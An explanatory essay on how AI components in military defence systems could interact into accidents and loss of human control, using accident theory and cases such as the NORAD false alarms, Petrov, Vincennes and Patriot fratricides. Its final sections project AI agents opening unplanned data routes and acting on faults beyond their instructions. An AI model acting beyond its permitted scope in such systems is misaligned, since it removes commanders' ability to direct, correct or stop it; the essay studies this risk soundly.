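# Unforeseen interactions between human-level AI and critical defence systems, and the loss of human control

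## Human-level AI and the defence systems it is entering

Armed forces rely on software to detect attacks, choose targets, guard networks and transmit orders, and over the past decade they have been adding AI to more and more of it. Several systems can each work as their designers intended and still, together, do something that nobody designed or chose. If that interaction can trigger weapons, people may die before anyone understands what is happening. Much of the public worry about military AI concerns a different danger, a single AI system that malfunctions or acts against its owners.

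A hypothetical air base has two automated systems. The first protects the base's computer network by cutting off any machine that starts sending unusual traffic. The second runs the air-defence battery. It compares each radar track with a list of friendly flight plans, and if an aircraft heading for the base matches no plan, it recommends that the duty officer fire. One night a routine software update makes the flight-plan server send unusual traffic, and the first system cuts it off within a second. Four minutes later, a friendly transport plane returns to the base. The second system finds no plan for it and recommends firing. The officer has half a minute to decide. Such recommendations have been right in every exercise, so the officer approves it, and the battery shoots down the plane.

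The loss of that plane is an interaction effect, an outcome that arises from how parts act on one another and that tests of each part alone would not reveal. Testers of the network guard would have checked that it isolates suspicious machines, and it did. Testers of the battery would have fed it flight plans and checked that it distinguished friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The problem was in the link. An empty list can mean that no friendly aircraft is due or that the list has gone missing, and the battery's software could not tell which was true.

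People lost control of the systems at the base with an officer's approval on record, in the sense that they could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop them. Nothing in the hardware or code was faulty. No enemy took part, though one who learned of the link could trigger it on purpose by sending odd traffic to the right server. A large literature on AI risk deals with systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but these two programs had no aims of their own and did what their makers asked.

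Ordinary software could cause this accident, and researchers studying industrial accidents described the pattern long before the current AI boom. More capable AI could make such accidents more or less likely, though both effects are projections. A model that reasoned about the missing list might have prompted a call to the control tower. The same model, with access to both systems, might also create links that no engineer designed, by restarting servers, changing rules or passing messages to other programs.

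### How near AI is to human level

Human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive tasks in a field about as well as a skilled person. The definition applies to each field separately because AI progresses at different rates in different fields. For example, it can reach this level in programming well before it does in reading an opponent's intentions.

The best-known public yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a task and then give the same task to an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or machines. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they then fit a logistic curve to see how success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds has roughly this form:

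$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run unattended. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

In 2023, the best models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert four minutes (Nichols, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026, relying on a report in The Information). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026.

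That figure is for 50% reliability, which is too low for an air-defence system. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The formula can still illustrate the gap. If β were 1 (an assumption for illustration, not METR's fitted value), a horizon of one 40-hour work week at 50% reliability would shrink to 10 hours at 80% and to about 24 minutes at 99%. A smooth curve also hides how uneven the results are. Nichols points out that in METR's raw data, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

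People outside METR have reanalysed its time-horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that a task's difficulty for AIs does not rise evenly with the time it takes humans. Difficulty increases much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The trend appears more certain than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

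The larger doubt is whether performance on tidy tasks predicts performance on messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam was testing extrapolations, so the gap does not measure error in METR's results for any one model. METR's update raises a similar doubt about tasks that require judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

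On this evidence, AI is at or near human level in well-specified software and cybersecurity work, and below it in at least some work where success is hard to score. Defence involves plenty of both. Guarding a network is much like METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Results on those tasks offer little information about how well AI can decide whether a blip on a screen is an attack, because that work is different. Showing that an armed force has connected a model to a weapon requires contracts, official statements and records of use, because even a high test score is not evidence of it.

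### What the defence systems do

A critical defence system is a military system whose failure or misuse could cause mass casualties, start or widen a war, or leave a state unable to defend itself. The main systems differ in their inputs, their outputs and who makes the decisions. The last row of the table covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and then order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

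| System | What enters | What leaves | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Heat readings from satellites, radar tracks, intelligence reports | A warning, with an estimate of what is coming, from where and how soon | Watch officers judge whether the warning is real; political leaders decide how to respond |
| Air and missile defence | Radar tracks, transponder replies, flight plans, early warning | Interceptor launches, or an order to hold fire | The crew, or the software alone once the crew has switched on an automatic mode |
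| Targeting networks | Drone and satellite images, intercepted signals, databases of known sites | Proposed targets with coordinates, often with a suggested weapon | A commander, with advice from analysts and lawyers |
| Cyber defence | Network traffic, system logs, reports of new malware | Alerts, blocked connections, machines cut off from the network | Software for routine blocks, analysts for bigger ones |
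| NC3 | Early warning, reports from the forces, messages between leaders and commanders | An authenticated order for nuclear use, or no order | The top political leadership; in the United States, the president alone |

The output of one of these systems is often the input to another. When satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, the warning goes to missile-defence crews, who need to know where to point their radars, and to NC3, where leaders have at most half an hour before an intercontinental missile lands. Both warnings travel over networks that cyber-defence software protects and can disconnect. The invented air base example involved only two rows of the table and one link between them.

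The last column does not show a distinction that recurs throughout the debate. A human in the loop must approve each action, as the officer at the air base had to. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. If an air-defence officer looks away, the interceptor stays on its launcher under the first arrangement but launches under the second. Some equipment allows both. The crew of an American Patriot battery, for example, can authorise each launch or switch the system to an automatic mode and watch. Routine cyber defence tends to keep humans on the loop, since malicious code can spread faster than an analyst can read an alert. Neither term specifies how much time the person has, or whether they can see anything beyond what the software displays.

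### What armed forces are using in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir, has a public record of use in war. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions to a person who decides. Maven combines intelligence and data streams from separate systems and speeds up finding and striking targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a Pentagon official, as saying that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, took place between those dates.

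Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams work at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, and the total does not show how many of the targets Maven had suggested. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the problem of checking targets at a hearing in Washington that September. One strike of the campaign had hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

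Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). There are good reasons to use one tool instead of several, but a bad data feed that once misled one group of analysts could now mislead all of them, and they would no longer have a separate system to check it against. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

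Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a Marine Corps expansion of Maven licences took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Harper, Mazol said the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands. These include Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, though giving its staff Maven accounts would not in itself connect the software to NC3.

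GenAI.mil has far more users and is much further removed from the use of weapons. The Pentagon opened the portal in December 2025 to give its workforce access to commercial AI models, chiefly for office work. It started with Google's Gemini, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), again citing Mazol, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it and about half a million do so nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number who have ever used the portal, so either the two officials were counting different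 things or one count was out of date. By either count, more than half the workforce has used it.

GenAI.mil is a portal for drafting memos, not a critical defence system, but two facts make it relevant. According to Harper's report on the portal, staff have used it to build 100,000 agents, and the department plans to put the same class of models on its secret and top-secret networks. Even an agent that only sorts travel claims can change a file that another program reads.

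Agents are also moving into targeting. In June 2026 Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* covered the launch of Agent Network, a Pentagon project whose key contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the tool "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This puts a human in the loop for the strike, but the agents still decide which options reach the commander, who may never see a target or a doubt that they pass over. The announcement describes a project still under way, with testing promised throughout development and fielding, and is not evidence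 that commanders have used Agent Network to choose targets in combat.

Defense One also gathered opinions on whether agents can do the job. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces, so some tasks must exceed what it can compute, and the model will make things up when given them. The argument is mathematically sound for a model that answers in a fixed number of tokens. It is weaker for agents, which can write out longer reasoning or use ordinary software for the calculation, and METR's results show how capable these methods have made them. An intelligence security official at the Defense Department with no direct role in the project raised a more practical worry. Many offices are starting to deploy their own agents, and the official conceded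 that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Defense One itself wrote that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

Several other programmes make headlines as though they were in service, and are not yet:

- The US Army has ordered TITAN, a ground station that gathers intelligence for targeting, and expects eight over 18 months, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.
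- Poland has signed a contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* on 30 November.
- The US Coast Guard is pursuing Maven as part of a modernisation plan, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.
- Technical staff working beside operators at US Transportation Command built dozens of apps during the Iran war, and Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes them as prototypes.

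Prototypes built during a war deserve more attention than the word "prototype" suggests, because a team that finds one useful has a strong reason to keep it running.

### Two warnings from 2018

The worry about interactions is older than most of these programmes. In June 2018 Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, the drone-imagery effort from which the Maven Smart System grew, after thousands of its employees objected. Two months later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published advice for armed forces, *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), which listed four dangers. Opponents could fool machine-learning systems with doctored inputs. Hackers could take over the computers running those systems. Systems trained by trial and error behaved unpredictably in conditions they had not met in training. The fourth danger, which Eckersley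 ranked as the greatest, was that interactions between deployed systems would be "impossible to model" and could fail catastrophically, inside one military and even more so between opposing nations.

Better engineering can reduce the first three dangers, but the fourth would remain because even well-made parts can interact badly. Eckersley therefore advised keeping machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command roles for the near future, and using it in logistics, repair and defensive cybersecurity. The United States has since gone well against the first half of that advice by making Maven central to its targeting. The second half may also be less safe than it sounds. In the invented air base example, the cyber-defence system fired no weapons, but the plane came down because of what depended on the network the system guarded.

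*Technology Roulette* (May 2018), written by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that military superiority helps to deter attacks but does not prevent accidents. Danzig added that new technology spreads to rivals, whose safety standards may be lower, so each advance increases the number of complex systems that can interact. He expected accidents, emergent effects and sabotage to follow, and wrote that the American security establishment would at times "lose control of what it creates". He thought that keeping humans in the loop brought little benefit, and that this benefit was declining.

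Danzig reasoned from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, and said that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. His forecast therefore does not indicate how often such failures should occur. Even without a failure rate, he could recommend designing systems to fail less harmfully and recover sooner, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and working with opponents on their accident risks, since an AI system that one country loses control of can harm other countries too.

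More recently, *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) applied the worry to AI agents. Writing from the National Defense University but giving their own views, they use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for a system doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. The term fits a single system that departs from its instructions better than it fits the air base case, where both programs followed their instructions. Annett and Giordano also worry that opposing sides' command systems, built for speed, could react to each other in loops that escalate beyond what people can follow or control, which is closer to an interaction effect.

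## How working components combine into an accident

The accident at the invented air base follows a pattern that the sociologist Charles Perrow described after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979. According to his normal accident theory, some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them, because of how their parts connect.

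*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the Three Mile Island meltdown for people who design weapons. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag for another system hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down, but its core kept giving off heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

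Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand, as when a seal stops an unrelated pump. Tight coupling means the links between parts are so direct and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A loosely coupled system can have the same unexpected interactions and survive them, because people have time to work out what is happening.

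The two properties also require conflicting styles of management. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that tight coupling requires central authority because small mishaps grow quickly, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment. Perrow did not think an organisation could do both.

Adding safety devices can create new ways to fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give this example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and accept Perrow's point that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Software backups have the same problem. Leveson (2004) reports in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that when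 NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software fault in the flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions.

Backups also protect less well than simple multiplication suggests, because of common-cause failures. Let *p* be the chance that a safety device fails when someone needs it, and *c* the share of its failures whose cause also disables the backup. The chance that both fail is then roughly

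$$P = cp + \big((1-c)\,p\big)^2$$

Suppose two devices each fail once in 100 demands. Both will fail once in 10,000 demands if their failures have no shared causes, but about once in 925 if a tenth of each device's failures have a shared cause. These numbers are invented, but the effect is familiar in aviation. Mechanics once left the O-rings off the new oil plugs in all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, which then lost oil pressure in all three.

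Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both properties if an accident could be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, since backups are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, fit interlocks or loosen the coupling, and a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Perrow himself listed radical redesign as an alternative to shutting such systems down, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A bigger weakness is that Perrow calls such accidents inevitable without giving a rate. Anything with a fixed chance above zero will happen eventually, so a commander needs to know how often to expect it.

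### Organisations that seldom fail

From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. Their subjects included two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarised their view: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

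These organisations gave safety the same priority as performance, studied near misses, and assigned important checks to several people at once. They also had an answer to the dilemma over authority. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. The researchers described such organisations as centralised and decentralised at the same time, with training so thorough that people far apart would respond to a crisis in the same way.

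Dulac and colleagues object that the systems in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organisations have nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which an interactively complex system by definition does not allow. The studies therefore do little to refute Perrow. They do show that good habits and slack in the schedule work well together, but war removes much of that slack.

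Sagan tested both theories on the organisations that manage American nuclear weapons. High-reliability theory should have held there if it held anywhere, because these organisations have strict discipline, a great deal of redundancy and strong reasons to be careful. For his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls. His summary, *Limits of safety*, names three obstacles. Extra safety devices often produced hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling let one failure quickly cause others, and people's loyalty to their own unit limited what the organisation learned from near-accidents.

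High-reliability theorists can reply that no American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and that in a close call the safeguards held. Sagan's evidence cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how close most of these incidents came to disaster. The point about learning is easier to check, because it predicts how officials will explain a near-accident afterwards.

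### Accidents with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's co-authors, argues that an accident can happen without a broken part, whereas in most of Perrow's examples something breaks, even if it is only a seal. Her standard case is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed although its legs and software both did what their designers intended. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

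Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, holds a model of the process it controls, gives commands based on that model and updates the model from feedback. An accident can follow when the model no longer matches the process. At the invented air base, the battery's model of the sky no longer matched the real sky, and no feedback corrected it. This also explains why reliability and safety can conflict. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but if the specification is wrong for the situation, a reliable part can repeatedly cause harm.

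Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that accidents caused by interactions among parts that each work as designed are becoming more common and more important, though she gives no count. She adds that scientific comparisons of her methods with older ones are only beginning. Her approach is good at finding a missing feedback path once somebody thinks to look for one. It is less useful for forecasting, because almost any accident can be described afterwards as "inadequate control".

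### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran missile warning from Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, whose *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects declassified papers on the false alarms, put the number at 1,400 missiles in a later posting. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Officers treated the attack as possibly real. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on high alert, and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellites had still not confirmed a launch after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliating.

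The false attack came from testing, which is a safety measure. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the fault. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that staff had been testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings. A separate $16 million test site ended the practice.

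The alarms of June 1980 began in another safety measure. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to prove that its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that assembled these messages began replacing zeros with 2s at random. Nobody at NORAD could see this because its command post had no display of its outgoing messages.

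*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructs what followed. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, since aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape. SAC's display then cleared, but later it showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

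By then the officers believed, with good reason, that the data were false. The satellites and one of the radars, whose direct lines to the command posts bypassed the faulty device, showed nothing. The numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a meeting of more senior people, to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also set off a standard series of precautions, and another military aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

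Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers then changed the format of the line-check message, installed a display of outgoing warnings and told SAC's duty officers to check NORAD's data against the sensors before sending crews to their planes. The command centres could also speak to one another over a secure telephone link, which a 1980 document at the National Security Archive calls "Voice Tell". Unlike a second copy of the same computer, the link did not share the computer's faults, so the centres could use it to overrule a false warning.

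Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the machine's error, and that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war. Their figures help to explain why the staff were good at catching such errors. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences on odd readings or changes to the sensors, and another 78 on readings that might have meant a threat to North America. The staff therefore sorted false indications from real ones every day, much as high-reliability theory recommends. But the senators wondered whether the same staff would have recognised a real attack that arrived behind a burst of stray data.

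Sagan reads the alarms less favourably, and argues that they could have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. This was a realistic worry, because on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included a launch whose projected path seemed to reach the United States. If the two had coincided, the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors showed nothing. Officials also explained the events much as Sagan's point about learning predicts. In 1985 GAO was still telling Congress that the problems had been a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, although it added that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The organisation did learn enough to fix the message format, but the chip got more public attention.

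### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report an attack to his superiors. According to Scharre, Petrov judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, suspected the new computers and reported a malfunction instead. The designers of the sensors and software had not allowed for sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile launches.

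American officers caught the NORAD errors by comparing two streams of data, whereas Petrov, in Scharre's account, caught this one by comparing the data with what he knew about how wars start. In Leveson's terms, Petrov was unreliable, because he did not follow the procedure, but safe. Scharre says it is unclear how Petrov's superiors would have treated a report of an attack, so the common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. But the incident does show that the system's safety at that moment depended on somebody ignoring its rules.

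### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Strait of Hormuz to investigate reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and matches weapons to targets, correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew, who had identified it as an F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending towards them. Nobody stopped the error before the ship fired two missiles, about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

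One reconstruction, by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, traces the mistake to a change of track number. Aegis had labelled the plane track 4474. A nearby American ship, the USS Sides, had entered the same plane as track 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that label and gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the computer accurately reported that this aircraft was descending. If this is right, the computer's answers were all correct, but the crew misunderstood which aircraft they described. A rival explanation is that the crew misread falling distance as falling altitude. Under either explanation, the accident fits Leveson's account better than one that attributes accidents to broken parts.

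The American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 had defective parts as well as bad links between parts. In late March, three safeguards failed together and a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The battery had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many training exercises, failed to prevent the attack. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the operator accepted the computer's label and approved the launch. Scharre attributes the approval to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

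Commanders responded by keeping the batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, Patriot computers reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Ding, batteries that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". An operator believed the report and switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile. The battery was still in automatic-fire mode, so it fired. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it followed that plane. The standby rule was a safety measure, but it made the automatic-fire mode easy to overlook, because switching to "ready" did not sound like an order to fire.

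Between these two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. Ding counts this as a third friendly-fire incident among 12 engagements, while Scharre counts two among 11. Both rates are alarming, but the chance of error in any one encounter was tiny. Sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force put the number of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly plane in the millions. If each of a million encounters carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

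### Whether the fault lies earlier, in development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that many military software accidents begin in how armed forces buy and develop the software, years before it enters service. He thinks Perrow and his critics both start too late, because their theories concern systems already in service. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding expects this to cause accidents because operators get confusing displays, nobody discovers how they will really use the equipment, and known hazards stay in place.

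The Vincennes shootdown is good evidence that displays can contribute to an accident. Aegis had no indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out during combat by subtracting altitudes taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had asked for such an indicator and told Ding that he "wound up literally screaming at my boss". He said the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

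An earlier Patriot failure illustrates the other two problems. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but did not hurry to deliver it because they assumed that crews would not run the computer for long without restarting it.

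The most recent accident Ding examines is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker off Singapore on 21 August 2017, in which ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to its backup mode, which allowed several stations to take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the ship turned sharply into the tanker's path. They had touch screens instead of throttles they could feel, and the displays were so crowded that sailors habitually ignored the fault warnings. The captain had grown used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. High-reliability theorists value experienced people who work around awkward procedures, but this workaround made the ship more dangerous because it removed built-in safeguards.

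As a contrast, Ding describes the software that planned flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with its users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this is a single case, and that the approach may not suit nuclear command and control.

Ding's cases show convincingly that development choices put crews in a bad position, but they are weaker evidence that the waterfall method raises the accident rate. The United States bought most of its military software that way, including many systems that never caused a death, and Ding looked only at American cases. GAO's 1981 study is also a partial counterexample. Its auditors found no link between the rules for buying computers and the NORAD alarms, which they blamed on faulty procedures and missing checks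 on outgoing messages. Still, a missing software check is a development failure of the kind that interests Ding, even if the purchasing rules did not cause it. He does not claim to replace the older theories. A poor development process can be the reason that a military ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system.

### When the component is a human-level AI

Every machine in these accidents followed fixed procedures. A human-level AI would differ in ways that matter to all of the theories. No recorded accident yet shows how, so what follows is projection.

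Engineers decide which parts of a conventional system can affect one another, even if they miss some of the consequences, but a human-level AI chooses its own methods. An AI agent told to keep a warning display running might take data from a backup or from the test site. In 1979 simulated data reached the live screens by a route that nobody could reconstruct. An agent with enough access could open a similar route as a sensible repair and close it an hour later. The system's interactive complexity, in Perrow's sense, would then change from day to day, and an engineer's diagram of the system might be out of date when someone needed it.

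NORAD reproduced the fault of 3 June by running its computers in the same configuration. A language model's output can also change with the wording of a message or the text it processed earlier in the day, so investigators who restored the equipment but not those inputs might fail to reproduce the fault.

Nobody can write a complete specification for an AI component that must judge whether an attack is real. An engineer can list what a valve must do, but not every case this judgement must handle, because the skill is most valuable in the cases that nobody listed. Leveson's argument depends on being able to say that each part met its requirements and the accident came from the interaction. This is harder to say of an AI component, because investigators may disagree about whether it did its job. Leveson expects AI in industrial control to worsen the difficulties people already have in supervising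 automation, but offers no experiment to support this.

Scharre adds that many copies of one program can make precisely the same mistake, while thousands of people are very unlikely to, because people are idiosyncratic. The officers in June 1980 became suspicious partly because the command posts disagreed. If every post had relied on the same model to interpret the same data, they might all have reached the same wrong conclusion.

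There is also a serious case that AI could prevent such accidents. In 2016 Scharre described autonomous systems as brittle, because they could not step outside their instructions and use common sense. In a footnote he allowed that a future general AI might adapt to new situations, but warned that it could bring worse problems. Today's models are far less brittle than the software he had in mind, and finding faults in computer systems is one of the things they do best. In most of the accidents above, there were clues that a capable assistant could have used. It might have noticed that NORAD's missile counts were changing at random, that track 4474 had just moved hundreds of kilometres, or that a battery in automatic mode was about to become "ready". At Three Mile Island it could have read all 2,000 alarms. Good operators repair faults that no designer foresaw, and an AI that did the same could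 make a complex system safer than Perrow thought possible.

How far this argument applies depends on what the AI is allowed to do about a fault. Reporting a fault adds information and leaves the decision with a person, although a false report can mislead. Acting on it is riskier, because a repair that makes sense locally can do damage elsewhere, as it did when the network guard at the invented air base cut off the flight-plan server. Dulac and colleagues criticise high-reliability theory on the same grounds, arguing that letting individuals act alone works in loosely coupled systems but can cause accidents in tightly coupled ones. They also note that people praise operators who break the rules and turn out to be right, and punish those who turn out to be wrong. Petrov is famous because he was right, so a designer who wants an AI to behave like him should also consider cases where intervening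 went wrong, such as that of the McCain's captain.

One compromise is to let an AI halt an action but not start one. Aircraft carriers apply a similar rule to junior sailors, who may abort a landing but not order one, so they can act alone only when doing so is safer. This rule suits nuclear launch decisions reasonably well, but in air defence there is often no safer choice, because holding fire can also kill. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, and 28 soldiers died at Dhahran after a Patriot battery did not engage an incoming Scud missile.

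## How outdated data led to the Minab school strike

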